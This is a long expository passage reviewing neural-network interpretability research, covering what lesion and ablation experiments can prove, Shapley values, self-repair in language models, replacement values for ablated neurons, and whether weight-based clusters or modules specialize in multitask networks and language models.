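One could easily fill this gap by calculating the average squared rank correlation between the neurons in each cluster built from weights, over a set of photographs, and comparing it with that of random groups. Hod and colleagues already compute these correlations to build their other graph. The test would use no optimized images, and strongly weighted neurons would not dominate the result, because rank correlations don't depend on the size of the activations. Duplicates would still need separate treatment.

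Correlations between neurons wouldn't show what feature they share. The tests that Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) describe in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* come closer, though they test single features and not clusters. Because neurons often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers first use a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Participants see one optimized image and nine photographs for a feature, with heatmaps that mark where it is active. They then either click where they expect the feature to appear in a new photograph or describe the feature in their own words. A language model converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, and the average similarity between different people's lists measures their agreement.

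One could adapt the agreement score to clusters by collecting a description of each neuron, or of each feature, and comparing how similar the descriptions are within a cluster and within random groups. This would test for shared meaning more directly than the visualization score. If each neuron responds to several features, a high visualization score requires only one pattern that excites all the neurons, and that pattern may be a minor part of what each neuron does.

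Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the older human experiments. They repeated the task of choosing between two photographs, but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the feature. People should have done no better than chance, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, because they could still rule out the wrong photograph by looking at the weakly activating examples. Accuracy in such experiments therefore overstates how well people understand a neuron, although this flaw does not as easily explain the advantage of photographs over optimized images within the same network.

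People's confidence is also a poor guide. Of the six vision models that Colin and colleagues tested, participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels. But they were worst at predicting where those features would appear, and their descriptions agreed the least. Comparisons by eye, like the one between one-sided clusters and random groups in halves-MNIST, can lead to the same misplaced confidence.

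## What does damage from a lesion prove?

When switching off a group of neurons lowers a network's performance on a task, it is tempting to conclude that the group does that task. But the result only shows that the network did better with those neurons in their normal state than in the state the lesion left them in. Getting from there to "this group does A" takes three assumptions:

- The network lost the ability to do A itself, and not something more general that A happens to need.
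- The rest of the network kept working as it did before the lesion.
- The lesion removed the group's contribution without adding anything misleading.

All three can be false, and there are well-studied systems in which each of them fails.

### Parts that a task needs but that don't do it

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) lesioned a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles, down to its 3,510 transistors. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as lost if the processor never drew the game's first frame.

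Lesioning any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when lesioned, 186 stopped only one, and the remaining 1,564 stopped none. By the usual reasoning, the 186 that stopped only one game would include some Donkey Kong transistors and some Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if it needs the disrupted operation while it is starting.

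The lesions could not show which operation a transistor serves, because each game uses many operations at once and only three games were tested. More data from the same games would not have helped, since the lesions were exact and covered every transistor. Jonas and Kording think lesions would be more informative if researchers could make the processor repeat a single operation.

Classes of images can mislead in the same way. If cats are the only furry animals in a data set, lesioning a group of neurons that detects fur will harm performance only on cats, and the group will look like a cat detector. If the data set also included dogs, the lesion would harm performance on them too.

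### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through brain damage, compare performance on at least two tasks. In a single dissociation, damage impairs task A but largely spares task B. Chater cites phonological dyslexia, in which patients can still read most real words but have trouble with made-up ones. A single dissociation rules out a general decline in performance, but task A may just be harder, so any damage would affect it first.

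A double dissociation adds a second lesion elsewhere that impairs task B and spares task A. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain both results, because task A would have to be both harder and easier than task B. Neuropsychologists have therefore often taken a double dissociation as evidence of two separate modules, one for each task.

In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut showed that a network can produce a double dissociation without having such modules. *Commentary on Thomas* summarizes the experiment. Plaut trained a network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning, represented as a set of semantic features. Concrete words had more features than abstract words. The network had feed-forward connections, which lead from spelling towards meaning, and recurrent connections, which form loops and can help the network settle on a meaning. Because concrete words had richer meanings,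 they made better use of the recurrent connections and so depended less on the feed-forward ones. Lesioning the feed-forward connections therefore did more harm to abstract words, and lesioning the recurrent connections did more harm to concrete words.

The dissociation revealed a real difference between the two sets of connections. But the two sets carried out steps that both kinds of word go through, so a researcher who inferred one module for concrete words and another for abstract words would have been wrong.

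Chance can also produce double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose that lesions in such a network lower performance on tasks A and B by 10 points each on average, and that the gap between the two losses is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points. Out of 1,000 lesions, about 23 will harm A by at least 8 points more than B, and about 23 will do the reverse. A researcher who reports one lesion from each tail will show a double dissociation even though the network has no separate modules.

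Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for uncovering structure and that each case needs other evidence. With clusters, researchers can manage the risk of a chance dissociation by fixing the clusters in advance, lesioning all of them, and confirming any dissociation on new images. The problem Plaut raises is harder, because his dissociation would pass all of these checks.

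### Backups and Shapley values

Lesions can also miss neurons that matter. Suppose a network scores 100 points if either of two neurons, A and B, is working, and 0 if neither is. Lesioning only A or only B leaves the score at 100, so single lesions would make both neurons look useless.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a team's earnings fairly, deals with this. Start with every neuron off and switch them on one by one in some order, noting how much the score rises with each. A neuron's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. For n neurons,

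γᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of neurons already on when i's turn comes, and v is the score. With the two backups there are only two orders. If A comes first, it adds 100 and B adds 0, and if B comes first, it is the other way round. Each neuron has a value of 50. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score of the intact network and the score with every neuron off.

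Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the two methods on a network that played Space Invaders. With 19 neurons and 51 connections, it was small enough to analyse in detail. Twelve input neurons received a compressed version of two successive frames, and six output neurons each stood for an action. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Nineteen neurons can be ordered in about 120 quadrillion ways, so the researchers estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 of those orders.

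When neurons were lesioned one at a time, two input neurons appeared essential, while removing the output neuron that stands for "no action" had almost no effect. The Shapley analysis ranked that output neuron first. Among lesions of single connections, the most damaging was the one that cut the loop from the "no action" neuron back to itself, even though removing the whole neuron, loop included, did almost no harm.

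This happens because one of the inputs excites the "no action" neuron, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, the neuron becomes overactive and the player freezes. Cutting the connection from that input as well restores normal play, and removing the neuron cuts both. Neuroscientists call such a reversal a Sprague effect, after the discovery that a second brain lesion can undo the harm from a first. So the loop is necessary in the intact network, but only to cancel a harmful signal.

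The Shapley analysis found the part of the network worth examining. But a high Shapley value doesn't mean that the intact network needs the neuron, since this network played just as well without it. The method averages over networks in which typically half of the other neurons are off, so its results partly describe networks very unlike the original.

The lesions that lowered the score most also tended to change the correlations between neurons' activities most, but this agreement didn't make the single lesions more trustworthy, because the changes in correlation were unrelated to the Shapley values. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) likewise report in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* that a unit's activity can be a poor guide to its contribution. These results are a reason not to treat a cluster's coherence as confirmation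 of what a lesion seems to show.

### Self-repair in language models

Lesioning part of a language model often does much less damage than the part's contribution would suggest. Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, by giving every possible token a score called a logit. Most are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Because the outputs are summed, researchers can calculate how much each part contributes directly to the right answer's logit, and compare this with how much the logit falls when they lesion, or "ablate", that part.

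McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, did this for a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than usual. Late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's score also lowered it less. The model compensated even though it had been trained without dropout, which researchers had suspected of teaching models to do this. The compensation happens within a single pass through the network, without any change to the weights.

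In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads in several families of models and on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

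Some of the repair occurs because the model divides the running total by a measure of its size before calculating the logits. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor by about 2%. The remaining contributions grow by about 2%, so the logit falls by only about 0.2 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the model has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair.

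The cause of the rest is disputed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes dormant backups in GPT-2 small, an early language model, when it completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The lead of "Mary" over "John" was originally 2.57, and ablating the three heads that mainly supply the name "Mary" changed it by only 0.28. Earlier research had identified eight backup heads for this task. Ablating them along with the main three did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

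Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the supposed backups are counterweights, which oppose the main signal all the time. The backup and counterweight accounts can predict the same loss. Suppose a group adds 5 points to the right answer's score, but ablating it lowers that score by only 2. A silent backup may become active and add 3. Or another unit may already have been subtracting 3 in response to the group's signal, and stop when the signal disappears. In the second case, the group's net contribution was always only 2 points, and the lesion measured it correctly.

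Changing the signal gradually can tell these cases apart. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal becomes weak enough, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in four models that were judging whether statements were true, and fitted a straight line to each downstream unit's contribution:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. A counterweight has a negative γ. Of 81 units, 68 responded reliably, and of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. The lines also predicted contributions at signal strengths not used to fit them, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. This is good evidence for counterweights, although it comes mainly from one task and from units chosen because they promote or suppress words for "true" and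 "false".

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found similar opposition without any lesion. In five of seven model families, layers partly reversed what the previous layer had added, and did so more strongly when the researchers amplified that layer's output. But *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that in one model, as researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information, one after another, suppression by other heads faded almost to nothing and backup heads contributed more. Counterweights therefore probably explain much of self-repair, but not all of it.

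It is unclear how much of this applies to the image classifiers that Hod and colleagues tested, because single lesions can't show whether an unimportant subcluster had a backup.

### What to put in a neuron's place

Later layers still respond to a lesioned neuron's value, even if that value is zero. Consider a neuron whose activation is 13 for pictures of dogs and 7 for pictures of cats. The next layer subtracts 10, adds other evidence worth +2 or −2, and outputs "dog" if the result is positive. The other evidence points to the right animal in 80% of pictures. Half of the pictures show dogs.

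| Value given to the neuron | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its normal value, 13 or 7 | 100% |
| Zero | 50% |
| Its mean, 10 | 80% |
| Its value for another picture, chosen at random | 50% |
| The best constant, anywhere between 8 and 12 | 80% |

The other evidence alone gives 80% accuracy, so the neuron's information adds 20 points. Setting the neuron to zero lowers accuracy by 50 points, because the next layer then gets a total of −8 or −12 and outputs "cat" for every picture. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, zero is a dose of −3.3 for a picture of a dog, or more than three times the normal signal for a cat. Replacing the neuron's value with one from another picture also lowers accuracy by 50 points, because that value is wrong half of the time and outweighs the other evidence.

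The mean works well here, but not always. If one dog picture in ten drove the neuron to 73, the mean would rise to 13. With the neuron set to 13, the network would classify every picture as a dog and accuracy would be 50%, while setting it to 10 would still give 80%.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish "deletion", the loss of real information, from "spoofing", the effect of a misleading replacement. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants. They tested the method on GPT-2 small with the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean, and 17.7% as much as values from other inputs.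 So by their measure, most of the damage from the usual methods came from spoofing.

The lesions in the cluster tests use yet another value. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes a lesion as setting activations to 0, but cutting only the incoming weights leaves the neuron's constant, or bias, active. A neuron with a bias of 4 then has an activation of 4 for every image, and one with a bias of −4 has an activation of 0. Neither value is necessarily close to the neuron's mean activation, which also depends on the weights and the previous layer. The definition by Hod and colleagues also allows cutting the outgoing weights, which has the same effect on the next layer as setting the activation to 0. The two cuts are therefore equivalent only if the bias is zero or negative.

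The random control groups are lesioned in the same way, so spoofing affects them too. Its effect cancels out only if the lesion moves the cluster's neurons about as far from their normal values as it moves the control neurons. Repeating the tests with neurons set to their mean or to the best constant would show how many subclusters appear important only because of the lesion method.

### Designs that support a stronger conclusion

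A lesion test should compare the damage across tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) did this for circuits, which are sets of components that seem to matter for a particular task. They found circuits for six tasks in five language models. For each task, they compared the accuracy lost from ablating its own circuit with the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

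For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had found the circuits. Yet for most tasks, ablating these circuits did more harm than ablating random sets of the same size and composition, so they would have passed an ordinary lesion test despite being almost equally necessary for unrelated tasks. For circuits made of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points. Those circuits were specific but less stable, since few of the same neurons mattered across examples of a task.

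The 2020 double lesions showed that lesioning groups together can reveal damage that single lesions miss. Testing every combination is impossible in a large network, so Gong and colleagues first remove a known group and then measure how much more each remaining component matters. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a true backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was not just detecting a weakened network.

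**Restore a group as well as removing it.** Removal tests whether a group is necessary, and restoration tests whether it is sufficient, given whatever else is still working. Suppose two neurons can raise a network's score from 0 to 100:

| Relation between the neurons | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both | Gain from then restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can do the job | 0 | 100 | 100 |
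| The job needs both | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Each does half | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Each neuron has a Shapley value of 50 in all three cases, so Shapley values alone can't distinguish them. Fakhar and Hilgetag also calculate an interaction score, which is the value of the pair minus the sum of the two neurons' values, each measured with the other off. The score is −100 for the backups, 100 for the pair that must work together, and 0 for the pair that splits the job.

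Undoing a lesion adds no evidence by itself, because repairing a broken transistor also makes Donkey Kong start again. Restoration is informative only if the network is still damaged in other ways or is processing a different input. Zhang's experiment restored class circuits in a network that was still damaged in other ways. To test restoration with a different input, one could set the neuron in the dog and cat example to its dog value, 13, while the network processes a picture of a cat. The output would change to "dog", which would show that the network uses this neuron to tell the two apart.

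Neuroscientists also use both kinds of intervention. *Connectomes* describes a simulation of a whole fly brain in which researchers silenced neurons to test whether they were necessary and activated them to test whether they were sufficient. They then checked the simulation's predictions by doing the same in living flies.

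## Do clusters divide the work in networks trained on several tasks?

Image classes may have been a poor choice for testing whether clusters specialize, since a network can use the same sub-tasks to recognize many classes. When a network is trained on several tasks, researchers know the tasks and can measure how a lesion affects each one. In such networks, groups of neurons that researchers identify by their activity or effects often serve particular tasks. Modules defined by wiring alone mostly have not specialized, except under special conditions.

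### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* builds on an earlier network by Yang and colleagues, which learned 20 tasks, most of them modelled on experiments with animals. The network has a single layer of 256 neurons whose outputs feed back into the layer at the next time step. It receives stimuli, each with a direction, and a signal for which task to perform. It answers by indicating a direction, which should match the stimulus in the Go tasks and be opposite to it in the Anti tasks. In the decision tasks, the network must choose the stronger of two stimuli. Some tasks add a delay, so the network must hold information about the stimulus in memory.

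To find clusters, the researchers measured how much each neuron's activity depended on the stimulus in each task. The task variance of neuron i in task A is

TVᵢ(A) = the average of [rᵢ(j, t) − r̄ᵢ(t)]² over all stimuli j and times t,

where r is the neuron's activity and r̄ is its average across stimuli at that moment. If a neuron's activity is 1, 3 and 5 for three stimuli in one task, and 3 for all of them in another, its task variances are 2.67 and 0. Each neuron gets 20 such numbers, which the researchers divided by the largest of them. K-means then grouped neurons with similar profiles. The researchers tried every number of clusters from 2 to 30 and kept the one that separated the neurons best. They put it at about 15, though their chart of the clusters shows 12.

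They then lesioned each cluster by setting its outgoing weights to zero, and tested the network on all 20 tasks. One cluster was specialized for the Anti tasks. Two others were specialized for decisions, one for each of the network's two kinds of stimulus, which roughly represent motion and colour. Another was active both in ordinary decisions and in decisions with a delay. So the clusters matched processes that several tasks share, and none was specialized for a single task.

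The clearest result comes from two tasks that present the same two kinds of stimulus. The network must judge by the first kind in one task and by the second kind in the other. One group of neurons varied in activity almost only in the first task, another almost only in the second, and a third about equally in both. Lesioning the first group left the network unable to judge by the first kind of stimulus but did not harm its performance on the other decision tasks. Lesioning the second group left it unable to judge by the second kind, and lesioning the third harmed its performance on all the decision tasks.

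This is a double dissociation, which can be misleading, but the connections support it. The first kind of stimulus sends strong signals to the first group but not to the second. The signal for the task of judging by the second kind of stimulus suppresses the first group. Each of the two groups excites itself and inhibits the other, and both excite the shared group, which has the most influence on the answer. These connections show how the calculation runs from input to output, which is much better evidence than lesions alone.

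The researchers compared how removing a cluster affected different tasks, but they did not compare this with the effect of removing random groups of neurons of the same size. The clustering also leaves out neurons that stay equally active throughout a task whatever the stimulus, because their task variance is zero. A network might need these neurons to represent which task it is doing.

Training on many tasks doesn't always produce clusters. The researchers trained 256 more networks with different settings, and the activation function, which turns a neuron's total input into its activity, affected the clustering most. Some activation functions can rise without limit, including the one used in most of the image classifiers above, which replaces negative totals with zero. Over 80% of the networks with such functions formed more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks with functions that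 level off had only two, the fewest the method could return. When a network learned the tasks one after another, with a technique that protects weights important for earlier tasks, far more neurons took part in both of the paired tasks.

In *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, the researchers lesioned each cluster of a 256-neuron network in turn, then added the reverse test, leaving only one cluster active at a time. A cluster's role in the same task could differ a good deal between the two kinds of stimulus.

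### Would the wiring reveal these groups?

The clusters in the 20-task network were found by grouping neurons by their activity, so their success in lesion tests is weak evidence about clusters in a weight graph. Neurons in the same functional cluster can have quite different incoming and outgoing weights, because they respond to different directions. A method that groups neurons by their connections could therefore split them up.

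The other reason is that spectral clustering ignores the signs of weights. The two groups with opposite roles in the paired tasks strongly inhibit each other, so they might end up in one cluster. Lesioning that cluster would impair both tasks and hide the specialization.

### Faces and objects in one image network

The same kind of specialization occurs in a much larger network. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained one VGG-16 to recognize the faces of 1,714 people and 423 categories of object. They ranked the channels of the last convolutional layer by how much lesioning them reduced performance on each task, then took the top 20% for each task, or about 102 of the 512 channels.

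| Lesioned channels | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% for faces | Faces | 92.5% | 30.5% | 62.1 points |
| Top 20% for objects | Objects | 52.3% | 21.2% | 31.2 points |

The figures come from *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization* (Miao and Dobs, 2025), which gives the drop in face accuracy as 59.8 points, although the accuracies it reports differ by 62.1. Accuracy fell by twice as many points on faces as on objects, but it also started higher on faces. The network lost about two thirds of its correct answers on faces and about three fifths on objects.

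Large drops in accuracy are expected here, because the researchers chose the channels by how much removing them hurts performance. The evidence for specialization is that lesioning the face channels harms face recognition selectively. The remaining channels still carry a good deal of information about faces, since the lesioned network gets 30% right, while guessing among 1,714 people would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

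Nothing in the training required the network to separate the two tasks, so the separation is a discovery about what it learned. But researchers have to know the tasks in advance to use this method, so they can't use it to find out whether the clusters an algorithm finds have functions nobody has thought of.

### Can a network do without its specialized neurons?

Miao and Dobs lesioned these face and object channels and then retrained the network on either one task or both. In some runs they switched the channels off only at the start, so the channels could recover, and in others they kept them off throughout.

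Accuracy returned to its original level or higher on every task in the retraining, even when both the face and the object channels stayed off, which removes up to 40% of the layer. Accuracy was worse only on tasks that the researchers left out of the retraining.

Miao and Dobs conclude that the specialized channels are not strictly necessary. That is true of learning the tasks, but the original network relied on these channels, as its 62-point loss shows. This loss is compatible with the recovery after retraining, because a lesion test measures what a network relies on with its present weights, and retraining changes those weights. Recovery through retraining therefore also differs from the compensation that occurs within a single pass through a damaged language model.

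To test whether the network would return to its old arrangement, Miao and Dobs let the channels recover and then lesioned the same ones again. Lesioning the object channels harmed object recognition about as much as it had originally, so these channels had largely regained their role. The face channels regained theirs more fully when the network was retrained on both tasks than when it was retrained only on faces. Miao and Dobs suggest that competition between the tasks pushes a network back towards its specialized channels.

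It is less clear what replaces channels that stay off. After retraining without the face channels, lesioning the object channels harmed object recognition about as much as before. Miao and Dobs take this as a sign that the object channels had not taken over face recognition. But a channel could do both jobs, so the more direct test is to lesion the object channels and measure accuracy on faces. Miao and Dobs acknowledge that they did not identify which neurons became selective for faces. Recovery might depend on a new specialized group or on small changes in many neurons, including some in earlier layers.

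### Two modules with a controlled number of connections

Testing whether wiring produces specialization requires changing the wiring and seeing how function changes. Béna and Goodman did this with their pair of 25-neuron recurrent modules, each of which has all possible internal connections. They set the fraction p of the 625 possible connections in each direction between the modules that would exist, then trained the whole network.

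The network has to name one of the two digits that its modules see. Which one depends on whether the digits have the same parity (both odd or both even), so each module needs information about the parity of the other's digit. For example, the network might have to name the first digit if the parities differ and the second if they match. The researchers train the network on this rule and its opposite together, to balance the two digits. In the basic design, each module produces its own answer, and the network uses the answer from the module with the largest output value.

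Q, the measure of structural modularity, is the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share that would lie there by chance. If each module has n neurons, there are 2n² connections inside the modules and 2pn² between them. The share inside is therefore 1/(1 + p), while chance would put half of them inside. So

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

| Fraction of cross-connections present | Number in each direction | Share of all connections inside modules | Q |
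|---|---|---|---|
| All | 625 | 50% | 0 |
| One half | about 312 | 67% | 0.17 |
| One ninth | about 69 | 90% | 0.40 |
| One hundredth | about 6 | 99% | 0.49 |
| The minimum | 1 | 99.8% | 0.498 |

Q hardly changes at the top of its range, even though the number of cross-connections falls from 69 to 1 between the third row and the last. This is partly why specialization seems to appear suddenly when Béna and Goodman plot it against Q. The relationship is easier to see when specialization is plotted against p on a logarithmic scale.

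### Three measures of specialization

Béna and Goodman measure how strongly each module is linked to each digit in three ways.

- **Probing.** They freeze the trained network and train a new one to identify a digit from the activity of a single module. High accuracy means that the module contains information about that digit.
- **Ablation.** They train one readout to identify the digits from both modules together, then mask all the activity of one module and see how much worse the readout identifies each digit.
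- **Correlation.** They compare a module's activity for pairs of inputs that share one digit. If the activity is more alike than for arbitrary pairs, the module is tied to that digit.

The ablation measure resembles the lesion tests on clusters, and the correlation measure resembles the coherence tests. But the ablation measure shows where a new readout gets information about a digit, not how much the ablation damages the network's own answers. The original network might not use that information. Learned weight masks, another way to locate functions, pick out the weights that a network needs for a task.

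For each measure, M is the strength of the link between a module and a digit, and b is the value that means no link. For probing, b is 0.1, the accuracy of guessing among ten digits. The calculation rescales M to (M − b)/(1 − b), then subtracts the module's score for the second digit from its score for the first. If the two modules' differences are F₀ and F₁, the specialization of the network is

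F = |F₀ − F₁| / 2.

Suppose a probe of the first module identifies the first digit 95% of the time and the second digit 30% of the time. The rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.22, so F₀ is 0.72. If the second module has the opposite pattern, F₁ is −0.72 and F is 0.72. If the second module has the same scores as the first, F₁ is also 0.72 and F is 0, because the modules are not dividing the work.

By all three measures, the modules specialized only weakly until they were almost cut off from each other. This is striking because the set-up favours specialization, since each module receives only one digit and the task needs very little communication. With 90% of all connections inside the modules, the modules still shared much more information than the task required.

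### What else makes modules specialize

Specialization depends on the data as well as the wiring. Béna and Goodman varied how often the two digits were equal. When the digits were strongly related, the modules did not specialize, since knowing one digit reveals a lot about the other. The modules specialized more when the network had to recognize letters and each module received letters from a separate set, because what one module learned was then less useful for the other's input. The face-and-object network fits this pattern, as its two tasks use very different pictures.

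Scarce resources also encouraged specialization. When the modules had separate inputs, specialization depended mostly on the number of cross-connections. When both modules received both digits, it depended more on module size, and the modules began to specialize when they became too small for either one to recognize both digits alone.

Measured specialization was higher when the two modules fed a common output than when they competed to answer, but the measures may have understated it in the competing design. There, one module often made all the decisions. That module needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialized. But the other module supplied it with information, which is also a division of labour, and Béna and Goodman point out that their measures don't detect this.

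Specialization also changed while the network was processing a single input. With many cross-connections, specialization dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. When the researchers switched on only one digit, both modules at first specialized in that digit. A single score for a recurrent network can therefore hide a division of work that exists only at certain moments. Most of the image classifiers in the cluster tests have no time steps, since signals pass through each layer once.

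### From the preprint to the journal version

Béna and Goodman first released this work as a preprint in June 2021. In the abstract of a September 2023 version, they present it as a test of whether structural modularity is enough to guarantee specialization, and conclude that it generally is not, "except at extreme levels".

The abstract of the final version, published in *Nature Communications* in January 2025, no longer mentions that exception, though the article still reports a sharp rise in specialization near the maximum Q. The new abstract summarizes the evidence better, because how separate modules must be to specialize depends on the rest of the design. For example, modules with a common output specialized without such extreme limits on resources.

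### What this says about clusters in ordinary networks

Ordinary clusters are much less separate than these modules. When the researchers divided the pruned digit classifiers into four clusters, about half of a typical cluster's edge strength led out of the cluster. If the clusters were equally large, a quarter of the strength would stay inside by chance, so Q would be about 0.25, one third of the maximum of 0.75 for four groups. Béna and Goodman's network would reach one third of its maximum Q with half of all possible cross-connections present, and modules connected that densely barely specialized.

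The comparison is rough because real clusters differ in size and n-cut uses the strength of trained weights, while Béna and Goodman count connections. Still, it suggests that the separation in ordinary networks is far too weak to produce specialization by itself.

Béna and Goodman's experiment shows that finding a cluster isn't enough to conclude that it has its own function. But clusters in ordinary networks may still have functions. Béna and Goodman fixed the modules before training and tested whether they would specialize, whereas spectral clustering looks for groups in weights that training has already shaped, so a cluster may exist because its neurons came to work together. Some of the clusters in the image classifiers mattered more than random groups.

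*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* also notes, from a mathematical analysis of simple linear modules, that a modular design does not guarantee specialization. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, networks had to remember two independent items. Two groups of neurons could easily have divided the items between them, but the neurons responded to mixtures of both unless training explicitly reduced the information that the groups had in common.

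Béna and Goodman's numbers may not hold in a large network. They acknowledge that their small networks and simple task might prevent specialization that would appear elsewhere. Greater size could either increase or reduce specialization. A large network has more spare capacity, which by their results weakens the pressure to specialize, but it usually also has harder and more varied work to do. The face-and-object network specialized without any imposed separation between modules, so strict separation can't be a general requirement. The conclusion that modular wiring and functional specialization do not always occur together is safer to apply to other networks than any particular value of Q.

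The halves-MNIST networks, which add two digits placed side by side, would be good for combining the two lines of research. Their first-layer clusters are identified from the wiring and already seem to process one digit each. Researchers could train a readout to identify the left and right digits from that layer, lesion each cluster, and compare how much worse the readout gets at each digit with the effect of lesioning random groups of the same size. If a cluster serves the left digit, lesioning it should impair identification of that digit much more than the right one, and the gap should be wider than for the random groups.

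## What do the tests show in language models?

Small groups of neurons in language models can pass demanding lesion tests, especially when researchers choose the neurons by their effect on the model's output. Clusters of larger parts, such as whole weight matrices, have shown much less sign of being specialized. Some studies that cluster parts of a language model never lesion the clusters.

A language model predicts the next token instead of choosing from a short list of classes, so researchers measure damage on questions that call for a particular skill, or on the next token after a particular prompt. They also use written descriptions instead of optimized images. Another language model is given the passages that activate a cluster most and describes what they have in common. Most of these studies group single neurons from the model's MLP layers, but one groups whole matrices with millions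 of weights each.

### Communities of weight blocks

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for groups of weight matrices (called blocks here) that support the same cognitive skills. They studied Llama 2, with about 7 billion parameters, and two related models, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. Each layer has seven blocks, four for attention and three for the MLP.

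Datasets of multiple-choice questions provide the link between blocks and skills. ChatGPT 3.5 read up to 100 questions from each of 174 datasets and picked the skills that each question requires from a list of 53. The researchers then pruned the model separately for each dataset, removing the weights that seemed to matter least for its questions. The importance of a block for a dataset is

(1 − |change in accuracy|) × (share of the block's weights that survive).

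Suppose pruning for an arithmetic dataset lowers accuracy by 10 points and leaves 80% of a block's weights. The block's importance is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If 50 of the questions require planning, this dataset adds 50 × 0.72 = 36 to the link between the block and planning. Adding these contributions across all the datasets gives each block a total for each skill. The researchers calculate the strength of the edge between two blocks by multiplying the blocks' totals for each skill and adding up the products.

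The Louvain algorithm divides this graph into communities, clusters whose members are more strongly connected to each other than their overall connection strength would predict. Its results depend partly on chance, so the researchers ran it 100 times and grouped blocks that often landed in the same community. They also built a graph of skills, in which two skills are strongly connected if they depend on the same blocks.

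The communities of skills did not match the categories that psychologists use. Bhandari and colleagues sorted the 53 skills into memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition, then compared these categories with the communities using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models at every level of pruning. Some of this mismatch may come from the skill labels, which include echoic memory (the brief memory for sounds) and auditory processing speed, because written questions hardly test these skills.

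The communities of blocks had different skill profiles, with p-values below 0.05 for every model and level of pruning. But Bhandari and colleagues had connected the blocks by their skill totals, so the communities were already likely to differ in their skills. The way correlation clusters are built in image classifiers similarly makes them more likely to pass tests of coherence.

### Retraining is not a lesion

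Bhandari and colleagues tested each community by training the model further on datasets with a similar skill profile, updating only that community's blocks. As a control, they instead updated the same number of blocks of the same types, usually one or two layers away. They also tried updating all the blocks.

Training all the blocks gave the highest accuracy. Training a community changed its weights more than training the random blocks changed theirs, but did not clearly give higher accuracy.

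As with the face-and-object network, results after retraining don't show which parts the model relied on before. The control is also hard for a community to outperform, because blocks of the same type in neighbouring layers may do similar work. A lesion test would disable a community without retraining, then compare the damage on matching datasets with that on other datasets and that from disabling random blocks.

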